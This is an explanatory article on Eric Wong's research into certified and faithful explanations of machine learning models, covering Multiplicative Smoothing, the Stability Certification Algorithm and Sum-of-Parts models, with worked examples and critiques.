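# Eric Wong's work on certified and faithful explanations of machine learning models

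## Eric Wong's aim and the basic ideas

Eric Wong is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how to make machine learning models reliable. Part of his work concerns explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. For example, an explanation might identify the regions of a photograph that led an image classifier to its label. Wong, his students and his collaborators try to build explanations with guarantees, which are exact claims about the explanation supported by a proof, a construction or a statistical bound.

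According to his University of Pennsylvania biography, Wong is an assistant professor who wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University under Zico Kolter and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT with Aleksander Madry. His thesis dealt with the robustness of deep networks to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. In 2018, Wong and Kolter published a method for training networks so that one can prove, for many inputs, that no alteration below a set size changes the prediction. Five years later, his group's work on explanations used the same kind of proof, one that covers every permitted change.

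Wong leads Brachio Lab at Penn, which describes its goal as reliable and explainable machine learning "in a verifiable or provable way" and works closely with cosmologists and surgeons. Explanation is one of several topics he works on. Schmidt Sciences' *Eric Wong* page lists him as a 2024 Early Career Fellow of AI2050, the organisation's fellowship programme, with a project on preventing the misuse of generative AI. A good share of his publications concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model past its safety training.

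### Why Wong wants guarantees

In *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center* (Pappas, 2023), Wong said that his doctoral work had dealt only with theoretical benchmarks. By then he was working with doctors on why a model makes certain recommendations in the operating room, and with cosmologists on what AI could teach them about dark matter. Both groups have to use the explanations they get. In the abstract of a seminar that autumn, *The Road to Explainable AI v2.0*, Wong (2023) complained that the field had many interpretability methods but no consensus on which to use, and that it was unclear what many of the resulting explanations "even mean".

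Wong states his aim most fully in the abstract of *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). He asks why domain experts have largely stayed away from explanation methods after years of research. His answer is that experts do not know what to do with an explanation when its exact interpretation is unclear and it does not match the way they think. He proposes certified guarantees to give explanations a "mathematically precise and unambiguous" reading, and benchmarks to measure how well they line up with expert knowledge. In *Provable vs Impossible Trust* (Wong, 2025), from September 2025, he listed the certification of "reasoning explanations", the step-by-step text that language models write, first among the highlights of his recent work.

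The abstract's diagnosis comes without figures on who uses explanations, but other researchers report the same neglect. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues write that explanations rarely influence real-world workflows. They attribute this to a different cause, the lack of an established way to fit explanations into systems in which people make the decisions. If they are right, a precise meaning would help experts but would not by itself get them to use explanations.

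### Features, masks and attributions

A feature is one unit of a model's input, such as a square patch of an image or a word token in a text. A mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per feature. The model gets the features marked one, and the rest are blanked out. For an input $x$ and a mask $\alpha$, the masked input is $x \odot \alpha$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

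A feature attribution is an explanation that scores or selects the input features that matter most to one prediction. Two attribution methods recur throughout Wong's papers:

- **LIME** (2016) runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. A feature's score is its coefficient in that formula, as *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) describes for methods of this family.
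- **SHAP** (2017) estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the feature joins those already shown, taken over every order in which the features could arrive.

An invented case is small enough to work by hand. A classifier rates film reviews, and one review consists of the two words "not good". The classifier gives these probabilities that the review is positive:

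| Mask for ("not", "good") | Words shown | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | good | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | not | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | not good | 0.1 |

Adding "good" to the blank copy raises the probability by 0.4. Adding it when "not" is already there lowers the probability by 0.3. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.05. The same calculation for "not" gives −0.45. A LIME-style fit that weights all four copies equally happens to give the same two scores, but LIME normally gives more weight to copies closer to the original. If each one-word copy gets half the weight of the full review, and the blank copy gets a quarter, the score for "good" becomes about −0.07.

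So whether "good" counts for or against a positive rating depends here on a setting in the explanation method, even though the classifier does not change. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell this. This is a small example of Wong's complaint that it is often unclear how to interpret an explanation.

Scores are also hard to test directly, so Wong's group usually converts them into a mask by keeping the highest-scoring features, say the top quarter, and blanking the others. The explanation is then a selection of features, which anyone can test by running the model on those features alone.

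### The goldfish and the axolotl

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give the example of a photograph that a Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier, labels "goldfish". They scored the parts of the image with SHAP and masked all but the top-scoring 25%. The model still labelled the masked image "goldfish", so the selection passed the obvious test. But when they revealed one more 28-by-28-pixel patch of the 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the label changed to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

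This is odd because the extra patch is real information from a picture that the model labels correctly when given all of it. The highlighted patches are enough for "goldfish" in one exact masked image but not in a nearly identical one, though a reader would naturally take them to be enough in general. In the same paper's medical example, one patch of a chest X-ray substantially shifts a model's confidence in its pneumonia prediction. LIME has the same problem. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows a selection of features that keeps the label "loggerhead sea turtle" until adding three more changes it to "coral reef".

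The researchers chose these pictures as illustrations, so the pictures show that the fault occurs but not how common it is. They also show what a useful guarantee would have to rule out. Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if adding more features to the selected ones does not change the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that the literature kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous.

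Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. One clinic sends mostly urgent cases, and the model has learned to rely almost entirely on that clinic's letterhead. An explanation that highlights "chest pain" in the body of a letter is plausible to a doctor but unfaithful, because the model still classifies the letter as urgent when "chest pain" is deleted. An explanation that highlights the letterhead looks like a mistake, but it is faithful, because swapping the letterhead changes the classification to routine. A doctor who sees only the first explanation will keep trusting the model, since only the second reveals the fault.

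Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They conclude that researchers should not use human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

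An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Faithfulness is hard to prove, partly because it is hard to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature. They expected strict faithfulness to remain out of reach, since an explanation is an approximation and loses some information, and they called for degrees of faithfulness instead. The certificates from Wong's group for feature attributions address the narrower property of stability, which researchers can prove or measure because it has an exact definition. These certificates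 do not settle whether a stable explanation is also faithful.

Matching an expert's reasoning is different from being plausible or faithful. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, a benchmark from Wong's group and its collaborators, point out that most automatic evaluations measure plausibility or faithfulness and do not test whether a language model "thinks like an expert". In the referral example, an explanation that cites chest pain could score well on a test of expert reasoning and still misrepresent the model.

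### Three kinds of guarantee

Wong's group supports the claims about its methods in different ways. Wong wrote the papers with others, and a student or another co-author is the lead author of most of them.

An explanation is faithful **by construction** when it is part of the computation that produces the output. For example, the total on an itemised bill is the sum of its lines, so nobody has to test whether the lines account for it, although the bill doesn't explain any single price. You, Qu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Sum-of-Parts* (SOP), where the prediction is a weighted sum of terms, each computed from a known group of features. Faithful CoT also takes this approach. A language model writes a program, and a deterministic solver runs it to get the answer. Lyu, Shreya Havaldar, Adam Stein and five others presented it in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), with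 the first three sharing the lead.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim like any other, and that models in this family should face the same tests as explanations added afterwards. Many language models contain attention weights, numbers that show how strongly one token draws on another. People once treated these weights as built-in explanations, until several studies cast doubt on them.

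A **worst-case guarantee** is a proof that a property holds for every change within a stated limit. There are usually too many changes to check one at a time. The goldfish photograph, for example, divides into 64 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. If each patch is a feature and the explanation selects 16 of them, the other 48 can be added in $2^{48}$ combinations, about 280 trillion. A proof has to rely on a general property of the model that covers all of them at once. Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS), from a paper with Anton Xue as lead author, provides such a property by averaging the model's outputs over randomly masked copies of the input, which limits how much one feature can change the result.

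A researcher can also get a **statistical** guarantee by testing a random sample of the changes and estimating how often the prediction survives. The guarantee consists of the estimate's margin of error and the confidence that the true share falls within it. Suppose exactly one of the 48 hidden patches changes the label from goldfish to axolotl when it is added alone. The worst-case claim that no single addition changes the label is then false. The statistical claim that roughly 98% of single additions keep the label is true and may be enough for some purposes, but it doesn't identify the patch that changes the label.

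The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA), from a paper with Helen Jin as lead author, gives this kind of guarantee for feature attributions. ARES, presented in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), gives it for the scores of individual reasoning steps. The ARES bound covers only sampling error. The scores depend on a separate model's estimates of whether one statement follows from others, and if those estimates are inaccurate, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

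## Certifying that selected features keep a prediction fixed

One extra patch was enough to show that the goldfish explanation was unstable, but proving that an explanation is stable in the sense of Xue and colleagues requires showing that no combination of extra patches changes the prediction. If an input has $n$ features and the explanation selects $k$, there are up to $2^{n-k}$ masks to check. An explanation that selects every feature is stable by default, so a useful one also has to be small.

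Full stability is out of reach for most networks, so Xue and colleagues work with two weaker properties, each with a radius $r$:

- **Incremental stability** means that adding up to $r$ features to the selected ones does not change the prediction. Wong's group later renamed this hard stability.
- **Decremental stability** means that removing up to $r$ unselected features from the full input does not change the prediction, which must also match the prediction for the selection alone.

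If 16 of an image's 64 patches are selected, a radius of 24 for both properties would amount to full stability, because every mask between the selection and the full image differs from one of them by at most 24 patches.

### Multiplicative Smoothing

A proof that covers many masks at once needs a limit on how quickly the output can change as the mask changes. A function of the mask is $\lambda$-Lipschitz if switching one feature on or off changes its value by at most $\lambda$, so switching $r$ features changes it by at most $r\lambda$. Ordinary networks come with no useful limit of this kind, so Xue and colleagues build a new model that has one.

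Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS), starts from any classifier $h$ that outputs class probabilities. It makes random copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability $\lambda$ and blanking it otherwise, and averages the outputs:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[h(x \odot s)], \qquad \Pr[s_i = 1] = \lambda.$$

This average is $\lambda$-Lipschitz because it changes by at most $\lambda$ between two masks that differ in one patch. The smoothing blanks that patch in a share $1-\lambda$ of the copies, so $h$ receives the same image under both masks and gives the same output. In the remaining share $\lambda$, the outputs can differ by at most 1 because they are probabilities. If the masks differ in $r$ patches, the chance that at least one of those patches survives the smoothing is at most $r\lambda$, so the average changes by at most $r\lambda$.

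In the worst case, $r$ extra features lower the top class by $r\lambda$ and raise the runner-up by $r\lambda$. The gap between them closes by $2r\lambda$, which gives the certified radius

$$r = \frac{\text{top probability} - \text{runner-up}}{2\lambda}.$$

The two probabilities come from the masked input for incremental stability and from the full input for decremental stability. With 64 patches, $\lambda = 1/8$ and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 2.4, so the certificate covers any two added patches. A gap of 1, the largest possible, increases this to four. The radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, so a $\lambda$ above 1/2 certifies nothing. Lowering $\lambda$ raises this limit but gives the classifier fewer patches in the average copy. If the explanation selects 16 of the 64 patches and $\lambda$ is 1/8, the average copy contains only two.

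MuS adapts randomized smoothing, a technique from research on adversarial examples. The standard version adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class the model picks most often. That class provably stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance. MuS instead multiplies by zeros and ones, so a hidden feature stays hidden. Additive noise can turn a zero in the mask into a small non-zero number, which reveals part of a hidden feature. Smoothing the mask then no longer gives the same result as smoothing the masked image, so a proof about smoothed masks would not apply to the images the model receives.

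The average also has to be exact, or the guarantee would be subject to sampling error. If MuS kept or dropped each feature independently, an exact average over 64 patches would take $2^{64}$ model runs. But the proof requires only that each feature is kept with probability $\lambda$, and these choices may depend on one another. Xue and colleagues therefore give every feature a fixed offset and use one shared random number to choose which features to keep, so there are only $q$ possible masks. With $q = 64$ and $\lambda = 1/8$, each patch is kept in exactly eight masks, and 64 model runs give the exact average.

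### What MuS certifies in practice

Xue and colleagues tested two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and the older, convolutional ResNet50, and a language model, RoBERTa, that classified the sentiment of tweets. They fine-tuned each model on randomly masked inputs and computed certificates for 2,000 inputs per dataset. Decremental radii were larger than incremental ones because the classifier is more confident when it starts from the whole input.

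Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ fell, most sharply for ResNet50. The 2023 paper describes the drop as small, but Jin and colleagues, including Xue and Wong, later wrote that small values of $\lambda$ significantly degrade accuracy.

The certificates are also very conservative. On 250 inputs, Xue and colleagues ran a standard attack that searches for additions or removals that change the prediction. The attack often found none within radii of up to half the input, or about 32 patches, whereas the certificate at $\lambda = 1/8$ can never cover more than four. The attack can miss changes that exist, so the true radius lies somewhere between the certified radius and the one found by the attack. The certificates are conservative largely because the proof allows for a patch that swings the output from 0 to 1 in every copy containing it.

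To compare attribution methods, the researchers added features in order of score until the selection gave the right class and had a radius of at least 1 for both properties. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most, but many of the results were close.

### Soft stability and sampling

Jin and colleagues measured how often the prediction stays the same as features are added, instead of guaranteeing that it does for every mask. For a selection $\alpha$, let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be the set of masks that add at most $r$ features to it. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of masks in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ that give the same class as $\alpha$. They call this soft stability, and a rate of 1 is hard stability.

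The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates the rate by drawing $N$ masks at random from $\Delta_r(\alpha)$, running the model on each and counting how many keep the prediction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, shows that

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

masks are enough for the estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the setting in the paper, $N$ is 150. The number of features does not enter the formula, and the classifier can be of any kind. Precision is expensive, however: $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ would take about 26,500 runs.

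Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each cut into 196 patches, and on more than 10,000 tweets. MuS gave no certificates beyond a radius of $1/(2\lambda)$, while SCA still gave informative rates at much larger radii. DebugML, the group's blog, describes the new guarantees as "orders of magnitude greater". That comparison makes SCA look better than it should, because the MuS figures include only inputs for which no addition can change the prediction, and a soft stability rate is a much weaker claim.

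The stability rate shows differences that a yes-or-no property misses. In one photograph, LIME and SHAP select largely overlapping patches, yet DebugML reports a rate of 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP at radius 2. Neither explanation is hard stable at that radius, so a hard certificate would not distinguish them. Across the image models, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

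### Why mild smoothing helps

SCA needs no smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above, often raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. To explain this, they write the model's output as a sum of weights, one for each set $T$ of features. A weight counts only when the mask shows every feature in $T$. Smoothing multiplies that weight by $\lambda^{|T|}$, where $|T|$ is the number of features in the set, because the weight counts only if smoothing keeps all of them. Effects that depend on many features therefore shrink the most.

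The invented review "not good" has weights of 0.5 for the empty set, 0.4 for "good", −0.1 for "not" and −0.7 for the pair. Smoothing with $\lambda = 1/2$ changes these to 0.5, 0.2, −0.05 and −0.175. Before smoothing, adding "not" to "good" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.1. After smoothing, the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.475. The drop is smaller, but the prediction still flips because smoothing also moved "good" closer to the 0.5 boundary.

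This example shows two weaknesses in the paper's theorem, which states that smoothing shrinks the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the stability rate by a factor of $\lambda$. The proof holds the distance to the boundary fixed, although smoothing can reduce it. It also omits sets that mix selected and added features, such as the pair "not good", which accounts for most of the change here. Including those sets would weaken the bound but keep the factor of $\lambda$. Better evidence comes from experiments on 200 photographs and 200 tweets, where smoothing generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for ResNets.

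### What the sampled certificate gives up

If 49 of 196 patches are selected, 147 remain hidden, and there are $1 + 147 + 10{,}731 = 10{,}879$ masks within radius 2. A stability rate of 95% allows about 544 of these masks to change the prediction. If the 95% is an estimate with a margin of 0.1, the true number could be as high as about 1,630.

The average can also hide failures concentrated among the smallest additions. Nearly 99% of those masks add exactly two patches, so the rate at radius 2 could still be 98.6% even if every single-patch addition changed the prediction. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which computes a separate rate for each number of added features and reports the lowest.

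SCA also offers a "hard" certificate when every sampled mask keeps the prediction. Despite its name, this certificate also bounds only the share of masks that fail. If all 150 samples pass, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the masks fail, which at radius 2 could still be up to about 165 masks.

The authors defend this trade by arguing that the worst-case guarantee was too limiting. MuS certifies the smoothed model, which may be less accurate than the one people want to use, and its radii are too small to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The authors also point out that medical imaging, drug discovery and autonomous driving already use probabilistic guarantees, but they concede that a statistical certificate "may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings".

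SCA draws the extra features uniformly, so a high average rate guarantees little when someone chooses them another way. A radiologist who wants more context will probably look next to the highlighted region, and an adversary will look for the patch that does the most damage. An average is suitable for comparing attribution methods across thousands of images. Wong's group later applied the same approach to reasoning steps in ARES.

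### Masked inputs can mislead the model

Both certificates depend on how the model handles partly blank inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues, including Wong, studied the resulting errors in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. When the fill-in colour changed, LIME explanations of the same network differed from one another almost as much as random explanations would.

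Both certificates remain valid despite this, since they describe what the model outputs on masked inputs, whatever the reason, but it does affect what they mean. Soft stability compares the prediction on each larger mask with the prediction on the selection alone, never with the prediction on the full image. If the selected patches of the flatworm lead to "crossword puzzle" and adding a few more patches does not change that, the explanation gets a perfect score. A user should therefore check separately that the selection reproduces the original prediction, which Xue and colleagues call consistency.

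Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in a ResNet by retraining it with half the patches missing, and the fine-tuning in the MuS experiments does something similar. The bias was much smaller in Vision Transformers, especially when the researchers removed the missing patches from the input sequence instead of painting them black. SCA is more exposed to the bias because it accepts any classifier, including one never trained on masked inputs.

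Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a repair that takes less computation. In their example, a classifier detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" after irrelevant regions are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a linear correction of its output scores, so that its predictions on masked inputs match its original predictions on complete ones. The correction consistently reduced missingness bias on medical images, text and tables, and was competitive with retraining. As with MuS, a certificate for the corrected model would not apply to the original.

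### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular feature scores can fail to reveal how a model behaves. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. Linear means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. For any score such a method could assign and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Someone who sees only the score can therefore do no better than guess whether, say, a higher income would help a loan application. In almost all experiments on eight real datasets, SHAP performed close to random guessing.

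This result doesn't apply to the certificates because they are based on running the model, not on inferring its behaviour from scores. SHAP is used only to choose which features to select. A random selection can get an equally valid certificate, though probably with a worse rate. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly once the question is precise, and prove that this works for some tasks. The theorem still applies to anyone who draws further conclusions from the scores, for example that the highest-scoring patch must have the largest effect.

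At small radii, running the model on every mask can replace sampling. Jain and colleagues report that a small Vision Transformer processes 128 images in about 0.04 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, checking all 10,879 masks within radius 2 would take under four seconds and give a hard guarantee for the original model. Radius 3 would take about three minutes and radius 5 about two days, so larger radii soon require sampling.

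*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models ranking the features differently. The guarantees of MuS and SCA do not concern rankings and apply to one trained model at a time, so the theorem does not contradict them.

### Certificates for other kinds of explanation

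Other groups have certified different properties. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify that individual pixels stay in or out of an explanation when the image is altered slightly. They add random noise to an image many times, compute an attribution each time and record which pixels are among the top-scoring ones. A pixel that is in that group often enough, or outside it often enough, gets a certificate for all alterations below a set size. The method abstains on the rest. It works with any attribution method, and they applied it to 12. The certificate does not show that the highlighted pixels are enough for the prediction.

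In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues apply the idea to circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find a circuit by running the network on a set of examples, and swapping a few examples can produce a different circuit. The new method deletes each example with probability $p$, searches for the circuit again, and repeats this many times. It certifies a component as in or out if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches agree, and otherwise abstains. The certificate covers any

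$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or substitutions in the example set.

The reasoning resembles the proof for MuS. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all $r$ altered examples, so the search runs on the same data as before. The vote can therefore shift by at most $1 - p^r$, and the formula gives the largest $r$ for which the majority stays the same. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the radius is five. In tests on image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones and had up to 80% fewer components.

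A circuit that stays the same when the examples change may still misrepresent how the network works. Anani and colleagues point to concurrent work by Hadad and others (2026) that comes closer to addressing this problem. It uses formal verification to certify that a fixed circuit remains faithful to the network under small input changes.

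## Sum-of-Parts models that add up groups of features

MuS and SCA certify explanations of a classifier that computes its output in some other way. In a self-attributing neural network, the explanation is part of the computation. You and colleagues define such a network as one whose output has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta(x)_i \, h(x_{G_i}).$$

Each $G_i$ is a known group of features, $h$ is a network that receives only that group, and $\theta(x)_i$ is the weight on the result.

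Suppose a model scores a photograph for "goldfish" and "axolotl" using two groups of patches. Group A scores 6 for goldfish and 4 for axolotl, group B scores 3 and 7, and the groups' weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted totals are 5.4 for goldfish and 4.6 for axolotl, so the model predicts "goldfish". The explanation is faithful by construction because it consists of the terms the model added. But weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would have changed the prediction to "axolotl", and the sum does not show where the weights came from.

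### Why single features are not enough

The simplest design has one feature per group. Neural additive models, for example, add up the outputs of one small network per feature. Weiqiu You and colleagues prove that single-feature contributions are inaccurate when features interact. To measure the insertion error, they start from a blank input, reveal a subset of the features, and compare the true change in the output with the sum of the revealed features' contributions. The total insertion error is the sum of these gaps over all subsets.

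The smallest case of their theorem is the function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ with all three features equal to 1, so that the output is 2. Let the contributions be $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Revealing one feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the errors for the three single features are $|a_1|$, $|a_2|$ and $|a_3|$. Revealing all three gives an error of $|2 - a_1 - a_2 - a_3|$. By the triangle inequality,

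$$|a_1| + |a_2| + |a_3| + |2 - a_1 - a_2 - a_3| \geq 2.$$

The other subsets can only add to this, so the total is at least 2 for any choice of contributions. It is exactly 2 when the shared feature gets all the credit, with $a_2 = 1$ and the others at 0.

With the groups {1,2} and {2,3}, each group contributes 1 only when both of its features are visible. Revealing features 1 and 2 gives a total of 1, revealing all three gives 2, and revealing 1 and 3 gives 0. These totals match the function's values, and the error is zero for every subset.

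The general theorem replaces the three features with three equal blocks of features and gets its lower bound from a linear program. Another theorem covers deletion, where features are removed from the full input. If the output is the product of $d$ features that all equal 1, removing any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature's contribution should therefore be 1, but the contributions of all $d$ features should also sum to 1. Groups solve this problem too. For any polynomial whose terms use $m$ different sets of features, $m$ groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error.

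Weiqiu You and colleagues computed the single-feature errors for up to 20 features and found that the totals grow roughly exponentially, which they state as a conjecture. The number of subsets also doubles with every added feature, so the total can grow this way even while the average error per subset falls. For deletion from a product, the lowest possible average is 0.25 with three features and no more than 0.18 with 20.

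The theorems also limit how well an explanation can predict the effect of adding or removing features, which is different from how well the model can predict labels. Since $\theta(x)$ may depend on the whole input, a single-feature network could encode the correct answer in one weight and predict every label correctly. Weiqiu You and colleagues nevertheless present the theorems as the reason earlier self-attributing networks were inaccurate. That argument works for neural additive models, where each term depends on only one feature, but not for every model their definition allows.

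### How SOP builds and weighs its groups

The theorem says that good groups exist, but someone still has to find them. Sum-of-Parts (SOP), which Weiqiu You and colleagues first posted in 2023 and presented at ICML in 2025, learns them from the same labels as the original task. Nobody has to mark the right groups by hand. SOP has three parts:

- The **group generator** is a trained attention module that receives the whole input. It scores the features several times over, and each set of scores produces one group, made up of the top 20% of features. For an image of 196 patches, that is 39 patches per group.
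- The **backbone** is an existing pretrained model, such as a Vision Transformer. SOP leaves it unchanged and runs it once on each group, with all other features blanked out.
- The **group selector** is a second trained attention module. It compares the backbone's internal representations of the groups and gives each group a weight. The weights add up to 1, and many are exactly zero, so a user has only a few groups to look at.

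The masks contain only ones and zeros because a feature that was scaled down rather than removed could still pass information to the backbone. Binary masks make training harder, since a small change in a score usually leaves the top 20% the same and so provides no gradient. The researchers therefore scale each group's output during training by the attention on its selected features minus the attention on the rest.

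SOP uses up to 20 groups, so one prediction takes up to 20 runs of the backbone. On ImageNet-S, a set of everyday photographs with outlined objects, accuracy stopped improving at about five groups, which would take a quarter as many runs. With two groups, the error rate was six percentage points higher than with five.

### What it costs in accuracy

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested SOP on ImageNet-S, on simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid), and on true-or-false reading comprehension questions (MultiRC). They compared it with earlier self-attributing networks, including BagNet, which adds up scores from fixed patches, and FRESH, which keeps a single group picked by attention. They also converted ordinary attribution methods into self-attributing models by running the backbone on each method's top 20% of features. One of these methods, RISE, scores features by randomly masking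 the input.

| Model | ImageNet-S error rate | CosmoGrid squared error | MultiRC error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified backbone | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| SOP | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| SHAP, top 20% | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| RISE, top 20% | 0.732 | 0.036 | 0.366 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | – | – |
| FRESH | 0.537 | – | 0.386 |

SOP has the lowest error of the self-attributing models on the two image tasks and ties with RISE on MultiRC. However, its error on both image tasks is nearly three times that of the unmodified backbone. Switching from the backbone to SOP for its explanations would raise the number of photographs classified wrongly from 10 in 100 to about 27.

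SOP's lead over SHAP is also small. The reported margins of error overlap on both image tasks, and the comparison allows SHAP one group but SOP up to 20. With only two groups, SOP's ImageNet-S error would be about 0.33, slightly worse than SHAP's. The version of FRESH in the comparison is weaker than the original, which trains a second model on the selected features.

Much of SOP's loss in accuracy seems to come from leaving the backbone unchanged. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested SOP with a larger Vision Transformer on photographs of birds, aircraft and cars. An ordinary classifier with the same backbone had accuracies of 92.1%, 93.3% and 95.1%, compared with 91.3%, 74.9% and 66.4% for SOP. After they retrained the backbone's last layers on isolated groups, SOP's accuracies rose to 91.9%, 87.4% and 91.6%.

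### How far the faithfulness goes

The sum in SOP is exact, but the generator receives the whole image before it picks the groups. In principle, it could recognise the goldfish itself and pass the answer to the backbone through its choice of patches. The real decision would then be made inside the generator, which the explanation does not show.

This has happened in similar systems. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that when a selector and a predictor train together, the selector can learn to encode the label in the mask. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. If there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can reveal one particular feature for each class, and the predictor can read the label from that feature's position. The paper also shows that two methods, L2X and INVASE, can leak information under looser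 conditions.

SOP is partly protected because its backbone never trains with the generator, so the two cannot develop a code together. But Jain and colleagues found that the pattern of blanks can itself sway a pretrained model, an effect called missingness bias, so a generator could still learn which patterns push the backbone towards a class. Weiqiu You and colleagues reply that Vision Transformers suffer little from this bias, and that blank regions are less unnatural in maps of matter than in photographs.

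They also tested for leakage directly by training probes, separate models that receive only the masks and try to predict the ImageNet label. A convolutional probe got 0.10% right on SOP's masks, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The same kind of probe got 13.4% right on masks from FullGrad, a gradient-based method. They conclude that SOP's groups do not leak the label.

In the appendix, however, a simpler linear probe predicted the correct label from SOP's masks 2.62% of the time, about 26 times chance, so the masks do contain a little information about the label. The probes still make it unlikely that the masks alone account for most of SOP's predictions, since SOP is right 73% of the time.

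The probes reveal less about how the generator picks its groups. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) distinguishes label leakage, where the mask reveals the label, from feature leakage, where it reveals something about the hidden features. Weiqiu You and colleagues tested only for label leakage. A probe that receives only masks also cannot detect a choice that depends on the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and the generator predicts "dog" and then selects the dog's patches. Dogs appear in different places in different photographs, so the masks reveal nothing about the label. The backbone then correctly finds a dog in the dog patches, but the explanation leaves out why the model ignored the ball. Jacovi and Goldberg call this pattern "predict-select-predict" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), and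 argue that one cannot rule it out when the selector trains on the end task.

In 200 bird photographs, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced everything outside a group with a uniform colour. The group's evidence in SOP changed by only 1.7%, compared with about 10% to 49% for five other part-based classifiers. This supports SOP's central claim that each term comes from its own group. But the size of a group's contribution barely predicted the effect of removing that group from the image. The rank correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for their own competing model.

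The likely reason is that SOP's groups overlapped almost completely, so removing one also removes most of the others. You and colleagues had noticed that groups from the same attention head, a subunit of the attention module, tend to look alike, and they used only one head for photographs and text. A user who sees five groups with different weights may therefore be looking at five versions of nearly the same region.

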